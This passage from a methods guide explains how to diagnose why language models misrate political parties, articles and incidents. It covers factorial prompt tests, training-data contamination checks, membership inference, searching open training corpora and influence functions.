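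A written rule may also leave out what coders do in practice. The codebook says to use "Unknown" when the available information doesn't settle the type of attack, and the coders used it for 4,328 incidents. JEV found less than 1% of these, even when given the definition. ConfliBERT, a model that other researchers trained on thousands of coded incidents, found 55%. Denney and DiGiuseppe suggest that the meaning of a code is partly learned from examples. If so, JEV's failure doesn't show that it disregarded the definition.

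### Dividing one error between two factors

When two factors are under suspicion, changing one at a time can mislead. In an invented case, a model scores the same article in four versions:

| | Short abstract | Long abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Without the journal's name | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| With the journal's name | 3.2 | 3.7 |

This factorial test covers every combination of the factors. Adding the journal's name raises the score by 0.2 if the abstract is short and by 0.6 if it is long, an average of 0.4. Lengthening the abstract raises the score by 0.1 without the journal's name and by 0.5 with it, an average of 0.3.

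The two factors also interact, since together they do more than the sum of what each does alone. The size of the interaction is

3.7 − 3.2 − 3.1 + 3.0 = 0.4

Suppose the user had submitted the long abstract with the journal's name, and the experts' grade was 3.0. The score of 3.7 is 0.7 too high. The name alone adds 0.2, the length alone adds 0.1, and the other 0.4 appears only when both are present. How much of the error is due to the journal's name?

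| How to divide the 0.7 | Journal's name | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Add the name first, then the length | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Add the length first, then the name | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share the interaction equally | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Share it in proportion to the separate effects | 0.47 | 0.23 |

All four rows add up to 0.7 and fit the same four scores. More runs would measure the scores more precisely but couldn't show which row is right, because the rows differ only in how they divide the 0.4. The equal split matches the average effects and follows from a rule for dividing joint gains that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, which averages over every order in which the factors could be added. It's a reasonable convention when each factor needs a single figure, but the abstract and the journal's name didn't necessarily play equal roles in the model's processing.

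Removing each factor in turn doesn't show how much of the error it caused either. The score would have been 0.6 lower without the journal's name and 0.5 lower without the extra length. Those reductions add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole error.

For most purposes, the four scores are more useful than a division of the error between the two factors. They show that removing either factor would eliminate most of the error, so the user can leave out the journal's name. A statement such as "57% of the error came from the journal" (0.4 out of 0.7) doesn't show that the percentage depends on how we choose to divide the error.

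Average effects have a similar weakness, because they depend on the mix of cases. The average effect of 0.4 for the journal's name weights short and long abstracts equally. If 90% of the articles in a real assessment had long abstracts, it would be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56.

Rounding can hide the effects altogether. If the model reported only whole numbers, the four scores would be 3, 3, 3 and 4. An investigator who started from the short abstract without a name and changed one thing at a time would conclude that neither factor mattered. If they started instead from the version with both factors, they would conclude that each was worth a full point.

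Each yes-or-no factor doubles the number of versions, so testing every combination takes 1,024 versions for ten factors and 262,144 for eighteen. A sample of these is enough to estimate average effects if the factors vary almost independently within it. Arnaudo and colleagues did something similar when they generated 200 job application letters with 18 planted features, such as years of experience and the prestige of the applicant's university. They kept the features nearly uncorrelated with one another and limited their correlation with the letter's length, so that length couldn't serve as a proxy for quality. But a sample that small can't reveal most interactions between factors, and a single wrong rating may depend on one of those interactions.

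### Supplying the missing facts

If the suspected cause is ignorance, the natural test is to give the model the facts. Take the small party that the model placed at 7.4 and the experts at 6.0. The investigator tries four prompts and averages several runs of each, with these invented results:

| Added to the prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Irrelevant facts about the party, of similar length | 7.3 |
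| A request to recall the party's economic programme first | 6.9 |
| A neutral description of the programme | 6.2 |

The description lowered the rating by 1.1 compared with irrelevant text of similar length. The model evidently wasn't making full use of this information when it answered 7.4. But this result alone doesn't show whether the model never learned the facts or learned them and failed to retrieve them.

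Asking the model to recall the programme can sometimes separate these possibilities, because the request adds no facts. Here it lowered the rating by 0.5, and if the model also described the programme correctly, some of the information was probably already in its weights. The model might still have guessed from the name Workers' Alliance that the party wants higher taxes, so details that are hard to guess are better evidence. If the request had changed nothing, the investigator would have learned little, because the model might lack the facts or might need a more specific cue to recall them.

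A corrected rating also doesn't prove that missing facts caused the original error. Perhaps the word "National" in the party's name pushed the rating up by 1.4, and the description of a left-wing economic programme pushed it down by about as much. The rating would then look right even though the name was still distorting it.

One way to check is to add equally detailed descriptions to prompts about parties that have similar programmes and that the model already places correctly. If the model already has good information about those parties, the descriptions should make little difference. If their ratings also fall by about 1.1, the descriptions are shifting ratings to the left in general, and the apparent correction of the small party is no evidence that the model lacked information about it. If the familiar parties' ratings fall by only 0.2, missing information is a much better explanation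 for the remaining 0.9 of the small party's shift.

### Edits that change too much

The codebook test shows that instructions matter, but not which ones, because the two prompts differed in the definitions, the ranking and the amount of text. A factorial test could separate the effects of the first two by also giving models the definitions without the ranking and the ranking without the definitions. The ranking alone should mainly help with incidents that have more than one recorded type, so an improvement on assassinations with a single recorded type would point to the definitions.

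Adding irrelevant text can control for length, but the text may itself affect the rating. JEV's vendor warns that the model becomes less accurate as the amount of irrelevant text in the input grows. Denney and DiGiuseppe propose testing this by adding a neutral paragraph to some of their survey pairs, but they haven't done so.

Sometimes an edit changes the form of the answer more than the judgement behind it. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked for the sentiment of 945 tweets about the US Supreme Court, adding six labelled examples appeared to raise Qwen3.8-27B's correlation with experts from 0.668 to 0.841. But without the examples, Qwen had replied to 941 of the tweets in full sentences instead of with a label. The 0.668 came from the first token of those sentences, so it isn't comparable with the 0.841. The examples changed how Qwen replied, but it is unclear whether they improved its judgement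 of sentiment. For GPT-6 Luna, the same examples raised the correlation only from 0.791 to 0.816.

Rewriting a text so that only one feature changes is especially hard. Splitting a long sentence in an abstract usually means dropping a "because" or an "although", and these words carry part of the argument. If the score then falls, the cause could be the shorter sentences or the weaker reasoning. Having several people or other models rewrite each abstract independently would help, since they're unlikely to damage it in the same way. It would also help to make a version that is reworded just as heavily but keeps the long sentences, which would show how much rewording alone changes the score.

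Some edits produce inputs that would rarely occur in practice. In the party experiment, every statement appeared under every label, so the FPÖ's name must sometimes have been attached to a statement welcoming refugees. The model's answer to such a combination partly reflects how it handles a contradiction, and may be a poor guide to how it rates ordinary FPÖ statements. An investigator can repeat the analysis on the plausible combinations alone and see whether the effect remains. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because factors that always occur together in real texts can only be separated by writing unusual ones.

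### Names in recall tasks

A recall task leaves little to edit. In the party prompts, the year is easy to vary, but the name is harder because it both carries political meaning and identifies the party. Suppose a model places Portugal's Partido Social Democrata, a centre-right party with a centre-left name, too far to the left, and the investigator suspects the words "Social Democrata". Deleting the name would remove the suspected cause, but the prompt would no longer identify a party to rate.

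The investigator could invent a party with a similar name in an imaginary country. If the model places it on the centre left, the words in the name can produce that rating when the model has no other information. For the real party, the model has other information that may completely outweigh the name, so the result shows only that the name is a possible cause.

Using the party's initials is a better test, because "PSD, Portugal" identifies the same party without spelling out the misleading words. If the rating moves to the right, the words probably contributed to the error. If it doesn't move, they may still have contributed, because the initials often appear next to the full name in text about Portuguese politics, and a model trained on that text may respond to both in the same way. The initials can also mislead the model, since Romania has a centre-left party called PSD.

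Replacing a party's name with its initials works best for large parties, whose initials are widely used. The model might not recognize a small regional party by its initials. The rating could then change for that reason, and the investigator might wrongly attribute the change to the removal of a misleading word.

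## Checking training-data coverage when the data are closed

Adding facts to a prompt can improve a rating whether the model never learned them or learned them but failed to use them. To tell which happened, an investigator needs to know what was in the training data, but the developers of most commercial models don't let outsiders see it. The investigator has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what the developer discloses, when it collected the data and how the model responds to particular texts. This evidence is easy to misread, because "the case was in the training data" can mean at least four things.

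### Four meanings of "covered"

Suppose again that a model places a small regional party at 7.4 and the experts place it at 6.0. The training data might have covered the party in any of these ways:

| What the data contained | Example | What it means for the error |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | The party's encyclopedia entry, word for word | The model could have learned whatever the entry says, including its mistakes |
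| A near copy | An older version of the entry, or a paraphrase on another site | Much the same, although a search for the exact text would find nothing |
| Facts about the case | News reports on the party's tax policy | The model had material for a good rating, so missing information is a less likely cause |
| The reference rating | The survey's table, with 6.0 beside the party's name | The model could have copied the right answer and apparently didn't |

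In a recall task, the facts covered by the training data usually matter most. A model can recall a lot about a party without having been trained on a given page about it. Training on the party's encyclopedia entry also teaches the model nothing about the party's economic programme if the entry doesn't mention one.

Contamination, meaning that the training data include the reference ratings, rarely explains an error, because a model that copied those ratings would have given the right answer. But contamination can hide errors. If a model reproduces the experts' ratings for parties in the survey, a high correlation with the experts is weak evidence of accuracy on parties outside it, which are the ones users most need ratings for. A single file could be enough to contaminate the training data. Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that the data files published with the original party study list the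 expert, manifesto and voter placements beside each party's name.

### What developers disclose

The easiest check is to read what the developer has published about its training data, and two recent laws have increased how much developers disclose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10% for large companies). For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

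California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. The summary includes the datasets' sources or owners, a rough number of data points and the period in which the developer collected the data.

Neither law lets anyone look up whether the training data covered a particular case. If a developer lists Wikipedia's domain, the model probably trained on the party's entry, but the summary won't show which version or whether a filter removed the page after scraping. A regional newspaper that follows the party closely may be too small to make the list, so its absence is weak evidence that the model never saw its articles. The summaries are more useful for estimating how likely a certain kind of page is to be in the data, which matters later when interpreting a statistical test.

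### Cases from before and after the cut-off

Dates cost little more to check. A model can't have read about an event that happened after its developer stopped collecting data, so an investigator can compare the model's errors on cases from before and after that cut-off. Suppose its average error is 0.8 for parties founded before the cut-off and 1.6 for parties founded since. New parties may simply be harder to place, so it helps to have a second model with a later cut-off. If the second model's errors are 0.7 and 1.1, new parties add 0.4 even when the model could have read about them. The missing period may then explain the other 0.4 of the first model's increase, provided new parties are equally hard for both models. (With the V-Dem codes that changed in 2023, a comparison of this kind found hardly any advantage for the later models.)

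Release dates can also limit contamination. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, Weidmann and colleagues used version 14 of V-Dem because it came out after GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 were trained. Neither model could have copied the 2023 codes from it. This protection is only partial, because about 90% of the codes had not changed since 2022, and a model could have matched those by repeating an earlier release.

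But both models matched fewer than half of the codes, so neither can have been repeating the old codes on a large scale. The three newer models, which could have seen version 14, matched only slightly more than half, far fewer than if they had copied it wholesale. They might still have memorised the codes for some countries or indicators.

The comparison becomes harder as companies withdraw old models. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) wanted to test a Gemini model on a set of Wikipedia texts whose supposedly unseen texts dated from March 2024 or earlier. The oldest Gemini model still available had a cut-off of June 2024 and had probably seen them, so Yi and Li had to build a new set from 2025 texts. A stated cut-off can also mislead if it describes only pretraining and the developer used newer examples in post-training.

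JEV's training data could be contaminated even if, as its vendor says, they are entirely synthetic. If another language model wrote the data, the text could contain what that model had learned, including expert placements. Denney and DiGiuseppe suggest testing JEV on a benchmark built after the date of the model version, since those reference ratings could not have entered its training data, either directly or through another model.

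### Probing for memories

A recall probe tests whether a model can supply something it would be unlikely to get right unless it had been trained on a particular text. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compares three existing kinds. In the first, the model has to fill in a name hidden from a passage. In the second, it has to pick out the original passage from a set that also includes three paraphrases. In the third, it has to continue the text from the title and opening words, and the investigator compares its continuation with the real one. The paper also introduces a probe in which the model ranks three snippets by how likely they are to appear in a named paper.

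They tried these on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the probes worked reliably. The AUROC (the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it) was about 0.5 for every probe. More advanced models gave more correct answers for both kinds of text, presumably because they could work out the missing words from the context.

The result depends on guesses about what the models were trained on. Janicki and colleagues treated Wikipedia articles as they stood in December 2020 as training data, and the April 2025 versions as unseen. Where an article had barely changed, a model trained on the old version had also been trained on most of the new one, so no probe could have told them apart. That may explain some of the failure on Wikipedia, but not the failure on scientific papers, where the older and newer texts came from different papers.

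For journal articles, it was simpler and more informative to test whether ChatGPT could identify an article's journal or department from its title and abstract. In the tests that Kousha and Thelwall cite, it rarely could. The only REF results ChatGPT could have memorised were departmental averages, which it couldn't have used to adjust a score without recognising the department. It also couldn't easily have relied on the prestige of a journal it didn't recognise. However, its training data might have included praise of an article's findings, which could have influenced the score even if ChatGPT couldn't name the journal.

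Someone who suspects that a model memorised an expert survey could ask it for the published averages of 20 parties to two decimal places. A model that only knows about the parties might get within half a point, a range of about 100 possible values, so it should give the exact figure about once in 100 tries. The probability of three or more exact matches among the 20 parties would then be about 0.001. Too few matches would be much weaker evidence that the model had not memorised the survey, because the developer may have trained it not to recite its data, and partial memorisation could still pull a rating towards the published one even if the model can't supply the decimals.

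### Parties inside and outside the expert survey

Denney and DiGiuseppe tried a check that required no new requests. If JEV recalls the Chapel Hill placements, it should do better on parties in that survey than on parties the survey leaves out. The parties left out have no expert placement to compare with, so the researchers scored both groups against positions based on manifestos. Averaged over the eight election years, the correlations were as follows:

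| Parties | Correlation of JEV's scale with manifesto scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In that year's expert survey | 0.618 | 0.525 to 0.699 |
| Not in it | 0.469 | 0.393 to 0.542 |
| Difference | 0.149 | 0.036 to 0.255 |

The difference was positive in six of the eight years, as expected if JEV recalled the survey. However, 774 of the 966 party-years (one party in one election year) in the uncovered group came from countries that the survey did not cover that year. If less is written about those countries' parties in general, JEV would have less training data about them and would show the same gap even if it had never been trained on the survey.

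The researchers ruled out a difference in the spread of scores as the explanation for the lower correlation. Correlations tend to be lower when scores are close together, but the manifesto scores were almost equally spread out in both groups, with average standard deviations of 20.1 and 19.8. The researchers didn't test whether manifesto scores are less accurate in the skipped countries, which could also lower the correlation, even if JEV had equally good information about all the parties. JEV might also have memorised the manifesto scores themselves.

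Restricting the comparison to surveyed countries probably doesn't solve the problem. It leaves only 192 uncovered party-years, an average of 24 per election, and a correlation of 0.5 based on 24 parties has an approximate 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.75. Combining the elections helps less than the total suggests because many of the same parties stand repeatedly. The parties that a survey omits from a country it covers are also likely to be the small ones, so salience would still differ between the groups.

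A cleaner test would use two independent expert panels that placed the same parties in the same year, only one of which published its results before the model was trained. Suppose the published panel put a party at 6.3 and the unpublished one at 5.8. If the model is reproducing the published survey, its rating should lean towards 6.3. If it is drawing only on other information about the party, its rating wouldn't be expected to share the published panel's chance error. A single party would show nothing, but if the model were closer to the published panel for 70 parties out of 100, differences in salience couldn't explain it.

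The terrorism codes provided a clue of this kind. The database's coders labelled 11.5% of the incidents "Unknown". Denney and DiGiuseppe reason that a model reproducing memorised codes would give this label as readily as any other. JEV gave it to 0.17% of incidents when given only the names of the attack types and to 0.95% when given the codebook. The incident descriptions in the prompts also came from the database, so they would have been a strong cue for the code if the model had memorised whole rows.

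They call this weak evidence against memorisation and note that JEV might still have seen part of the database. It might also have remembered some codes but tended to avoid answering "Unknown". Other unusual features of a reference could also be used to test for memorisation. For example, if a published table contains a misprint, a model that repeats the wrong figure has probably learned it from the table or a copy.

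### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. Texts in the training data are called members. The test relies on the fact that training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts it trains on.

The investigator first gives the text a score. The simplest is the average log-probability of its tokens,

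s(x) = (1/L) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)]

where L is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of a token given the ones before it. The rule is then to call the text a member if its score is above a threshold. If the threshold is −2.5, a newspaper article with an average of −2.1 counts as a member, and one with −2.9 does not.

Choosing the threshold requires texts already known to be members or non-members. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A lower threshold flags more members but also more non-members. The AUROC summarises the test's performance across all thresholds.

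Some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. A sentence such as "The party won two seats in the regional parliament" would get a fairly high probability from almost any model. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, correct for this by also measuring the model's uncertainty before each token. Their score is, in essence,

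average loss − c × average uncertainty

where the loss is the negative log-probability of the actual token, the uncertainty is the entropy of the model's predictions for that position, and c is a positive constant. Lower scores are stronger evidence of membership. Suppose two passages both have a loss of 2.0, but the uncertainty is 2.0 for the first and 3.0 for the second. With c = 0.5, their scores are 1.0 and 0.5. The second passage looks more like a member, because the model predicted its words as well as those of the first despite being less sure what would come next. The full method, which also skips repeats of a token within a passage, improved on the average AUROC of existing methods by up to 3.5%.

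Both calculations require a probability for every token in a text the user supplies, and most commercial services don't report these. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate word probabilities by sampling. They show the model the beginning of a passage and ask for the next word several times. They estimate the real next word's probability from the share of replies that match it, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. They then move one word further and repeat until the end of the passage.

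They also run the procedure with seven non-member texts placed before the passage, and again with seven member texts. The non-member texts tend to lower a passage's probability more if the passage is a member, so comparing the two conditions helps the test distinguish members from non-members. With ten samples per word, 240 passages of about 32 words took roughly 240,000 requests per model. The cost ranged from $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to $267 for GPT-5-Chat, or about $0.33 to $1.11 per passage.

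At a false-positive rate of 5%, the method detected an average of 42.0% of members across three commercial models. It found 22.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.3% for GPT-5-Chat.

### How the choice of texts inflates results

Those figures may depend heavily on the choice of passages. The passages came from the set that Yi and Li built, in which the members are Wikipedia texts about events added in 2015 and 2016 and the non-members are about events added between March and September 2025. The two groups mention different years, people and technologies. A model's training data will also include many other texts about the events of 2015 and none about those of mid-2025, so the model should predict the older passages better even if its developer had removed those exact articles.

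A high score may then mean that the training data contained facts about the event rather than the passage itself. That could be more useful to know when diagnosing a wrong rating, but a test of exact membership isn't meant to measure it.

Results from Niu and colleagues suggest how large the effect could be. On the date-split passages, the AUROC for Pythia-6.9B, an open model, was 0.890. On Wikipedia passages that researchers had randomly divided into training and held-out data, it was 0.655 for a version of the same model trained on deduplicated text. For general web pages it was 0.569. The comparison isn't perfect, because the passages and the number of samples also differed, but the harder test gave a much lower result despite using ten times as many samples per word.

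In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a test set that removes such differences as far as possible. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect, so they knew which texts were members. They matched members and non-members on the words they used and, where the data allowed, on their dates and quality. They also rejected any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the training data. The average overlap in the remaining non-members was 5.31%.

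As a check, they trained a simple classifier to guess membership from the words of each text, without using the language model. Its AUROC was 0.50, so guessing from vocabulary was no better than chance. If it had scored well, good results from a membership test would not have been evidence that the language model remembered anything.

On these texts, the best of 18 membership tests averaged an AUROC of only 0.68, even though the tests had access to token probabilities. One of the two tests that tied for best adjusts the model's score for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. It averaged 0.59 on pretraining texts, from which a model would learn most of what it knows about a party. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect. The benchmark excludes Wikipedia's pretraining text because Shi and colleagues could not find suitable Wikipedia text that was not in the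 training data.

Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed the AUROC of some tests by as much as 0.42. Depending on the direction of the mismatch, a shift of that size could raise the score of a test that performs at chance from 0.5 to 0.92, or make a useful test look worse than chance.

### What one test result is worth

Suppose a test really does detect 42% of the texts in the training data, with a false-positive rate of 5%, and an investigator applies it to a regional newspaper's article about the party. Based on the developer's disclosures, the investigator estimates a 20% probability that the article was in the training data.

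Out of 1,000 such articles, 200 would be members and the test would flag 84 of them. It would also flag 40 of the 800 non-members. A positive result therefore raises the probability of membership from 20% to 84/124, or about 68%. Of the articles it didn't flag, 116 would be members and 760 would not, so a negative result lowers the probability only to 116/876, or about 13%. With the same starting probability, the detection rates for the three commercial models give these results:

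| Model | Members detected | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.1% | 52% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 65% | 14% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 67.3% | 77% | 8% |

A negative result is only weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because for two of the three models the test misses most texts that were included. For Claude, even a positive result leaves the probability of inclusion near 50%. If the investigator had started with a probability of 5% instead of 20%, a positive result would raise it to only about 31%, assuming the average detection rate of 42%.

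The false-positive rate is uncertain too. Niu and colleagues had 113 non-members left after setting aside passages for the prefixes, so 5% amounts to five or six passages. They also measured the rate on Wikipedia texts, and it might be quite different for newspaper articles. If the true rate for those were 10%, a positive result would raise the probability from 20% to only 51%.

To set the threshold, the investigator needs newspaper articles known to be members and others known not to be, but a closed model's developer withholds that information. They can take the non-members from articles published after the cut-off, but then the two groups differ in date again. The texts placed before the passage cause a similar problem. In a test on Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.565 when the researchers took those texts from computer code instead of Wikipedia. It fell to 0.487, no better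 than chance, when 6 of the 14 texts were mislabelled.

Testing more passages from the same article helps less than it might seem to. If the first passage scored high because it is written in standard newspaper prose, the others probably will too. An investigator who multiplied the evidence as if the results were independent would be far too confident.

### From presence to cause

Even word-for-word recitation doesn't prove that a text was in the training data. Researchers often count a text as included if it shares a long enough sequence of tokens with the data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this definition in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They found texts that a model could complete verbatim, removed every training example that counted as containing them, and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model could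 still complete some of the texts, often because near copies or shorter overlapping fragments remained. The researchers also constructed training data that taught models to complete a chosen text without containing it under this definition.

Whether a model was trained on a text itself or only on paraphrases of it matters a great deal in a copyright dispute, but less for explaining why the model rated a party wrongly. If the model learned about the party's economic programme from three paraphrases of its encyclopedia entry, it had the relevant facts even if the entry itself was not in the data.

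Showing that a page caused an error is much harder than showing that it was in the training data. Suppose a page on a hostile website calls the party extremist, and the developer confirms that the model trained on it. The model may also have trained on hundreds of other pages about the party, including the party's own. It might have given the same 7.4 without the hostile page, perhaps because of the word "National" in the party's name. To show that the page contributed to the error, someone would have to train the model without it and see whether the rating moved towards 6.0, or reliably estimate the result of doing so. Both require access to the training data.

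## Searching and tracing the data of open models

For a few models, an investigator can look up the hostile page, because the developers have published everything the models trained on. Shi and colleagues name only two families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, with complete public data for all three stages of training: pretraining, mid-training and post-training. In mid-training, the developer continues training the model on a smaller and more carefully selected set of texts. Both families come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

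### Why open weights are not enough

Anyone can download Qwen3.8-27B and follow its calculation from prompt to rating, but its weights don't show which documents shaped them. With OLMo 2, the investigator can search the training text for the party's encyclopedia entry, or for the party's name beside the experts' 6.0, instead of relying on a membership test.

The post-training data are worth searching separately. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that they make up only 1.7 million of the largest OLMo 2 model's roughly 3.2 billion training documents. An investigator could pull out the examples in which a user asks for a grade or a rating. If nearly all the preferred replies were near the middle of the scale, that would support the idea that post-training taught the model to avoid extreme numbers.

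### How the search works

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every query would take far too long. Infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, avoids this by building a list in advance of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Workers' Alliance" are therefore next to each other in the list. To find them, the program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. This takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. The number of matching entries is the number of times the phrase occurs in the data.

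OLMoTrace starts from the model's reply instead of a phrase chosen by the user. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive, about one for every 20 tokens. For each stretch it fetches up to ten documents. It then ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and reply together as the query. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a test on 98 replies with an average of 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds per reply. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

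Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents OLMoTrace shows as causes of the reply or as evidence for it. The tool is also little help with a bare rating such as "7", because the digit occurs in a vast number of documents and OLMoTrace would show ten of them at random. The investigator has to trace a written rationale instead, and its words may have little to do with the rating.

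### What a search misses

A search for exact words fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace was good at finding the source of very short code snippets, but not of longer ones once someone had renamed the variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, and the short pieces that remained occurred in many other programs. A paraphrased newspaper article about a party would cause the same problem.

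Names are unreliable too. After its first sentence, an article may call the party "the Alliance", "the party" or "they". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the names, nicknames and pronouns in English Wikipedia with the person or thing they refer to. They then compared ways of searching for 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each passage was about the right one. When they retrieved many passages per entity, at least 97% of those found through the labels were correct. For searches that matched the official name and its capitals, the figure was 84%. Adding every known alias and ignoring capitals reduced it to 27%, because so many aliases also mean something else. A search for "PSD", for example, would mix up the Portuguese and Romanian parties.

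The fact may also not appear in any single document. One article might say that the party grew out of an older movement, and another that the movement wanted to abolish income tax. A model could connect the two, but a search for documents containing both the party's name and "income tax" would find neither. The search would also miss documents in other languages, which matters for a regional party covered mostly by the regional press.

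### Amount of text and accuracy

After counting the documents about a party, an investigator needs to know how much text is enough. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) began this line of work with quiz questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model of that time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

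The counts were rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about obscure subjects might also be harder. Human raters did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that those questions weren't confusing. But the raters had the background text in front of them, so their results don't show that the facts were equally easy to remember.

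Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models they trained on Wikipedia. Accuracy tracked the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer more closely than the number mentioning either one, or how often people viewed the subject's page. For party ratings, this suggests counting the documents that discuss the party's policies, because the number that merely name the party mostly measures its salience. Even the better count doesn't reliably predict which facts a model will retain. The largest of these models learned some facts that appeared in its training data ten times or fewer and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times.

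Even when a document is in the training data, the model may not have learned much from it. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that finds a relevant pretraining document and adds it to the prompt, and reports that this substantially improved answers to questions that few training documents covered. Someone investigating a party rating from OLMo 2 could do the same. If adding an article from the training data to the prompt corrects the rating, the model was trained on those facts but had not learned them well enough or had failed to use them.

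### Removing documents and retraining

These correlations don't show that more text causes better answers. To test that, Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of questions and retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had few. But the deletions also cut the training data, and so the amount of training, by about 30%.

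Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, added a control for this. They took a small model trained on English, continued its training on different versions of a Persian text collection, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts with five possible answers each:

| Persian training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
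| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% |
| With a similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2% |

Removing unrelated text made no real difference, so the loss of relevant text caused the fall. When only the sentences that named both subject and answer were deleted, the model still had much of the knowledge. Oji and colleagues suspect it learned the facts by combining separate sentences in the same document.

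Some knowledge seems to have carried over from English to Persian, even when no Persian sentence named the subject. The model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 24.4% of those it didn't. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English data showed almost no transfer. A party's rating in one language could therefore depend partly on text in another, at least if the party appears often in that text.

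Retraining a model from a copy saved partway through training takes less compute than retraining it from the start. The OLMo developers also publish such copies, so in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a saved copy, replaced selected documents in the next batch of data and continued training. They chose facts that OLMo 2 had learned from that batch. After they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Replacing every document that mentioned either one stopped the learning altogether, but that meant changing 17% to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

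In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents about certain professions, and the model's bias about who does those jobs decreased. Of these experiments, this one is most like rewriting hostile coverage of a party to see whether the party's rating changes. None of the experiments measured expert-style ratings, which depend on how a model weighs many facts, not only on whether it can recall one.

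### The effect of a single document

Training-data attribution tries to estimate the effect of each document separately. For a case x, such as the small party, let r(x; D) be the rating by a model trained on data D. The effect of document z is

r(x; D) − r(x; D without z)

If the rating is 7.4 with a hostile page in the data and would be 7.3 without it, the page raised the rating by 0.1. The expected score is the best choice for r, because a whole-number rating could hide such a small change.

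The second term belongs to a model trained without the page, which doesn't exist. Nobody can subtract the page's effect from the finished weights, because the adjustment it caused changed the starting point for every later adjustment. Computing the effect exactly requires training again without the page, and doing the same for each of the other documents would take another 3.2 billion runs. Even that may not be enough, since Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same part of training on identical data in the same order. Suppose such repeats make the party's rating vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the page raises it by 0.001. Estimating the page's effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would take 80,000 training runs with the page and 80,000 without.

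Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. The basic score is

I(z, x) = gₓᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where g_z describes how the loss on the document would change if each weight increased slightly, and gₓ does the same for the loss on the model's answer. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly these slopes themselves change, averaged over the training data. With a single weight, suppose gₓ = −0.2, g_z = −0.5 and H = 2, so the score is 0.05. Both losses fall as the weight increases, so giving the page more emphasis in training would also make the answer more likely. A larger H means that the rest of the data hold the weight more firmly in place, which reduces the page's influence.

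This score measures the effect on the probability of one answer, not on the rating. A page could lower the expected score while making a 7 more likely, if it takes that probability from 8 and 9. Someone studying a rating error should therefore replace gₓ with the slope of the expected score and reverse the sign, because a lower loss makes an answer more likely, while a lower expected score means a lower rating.

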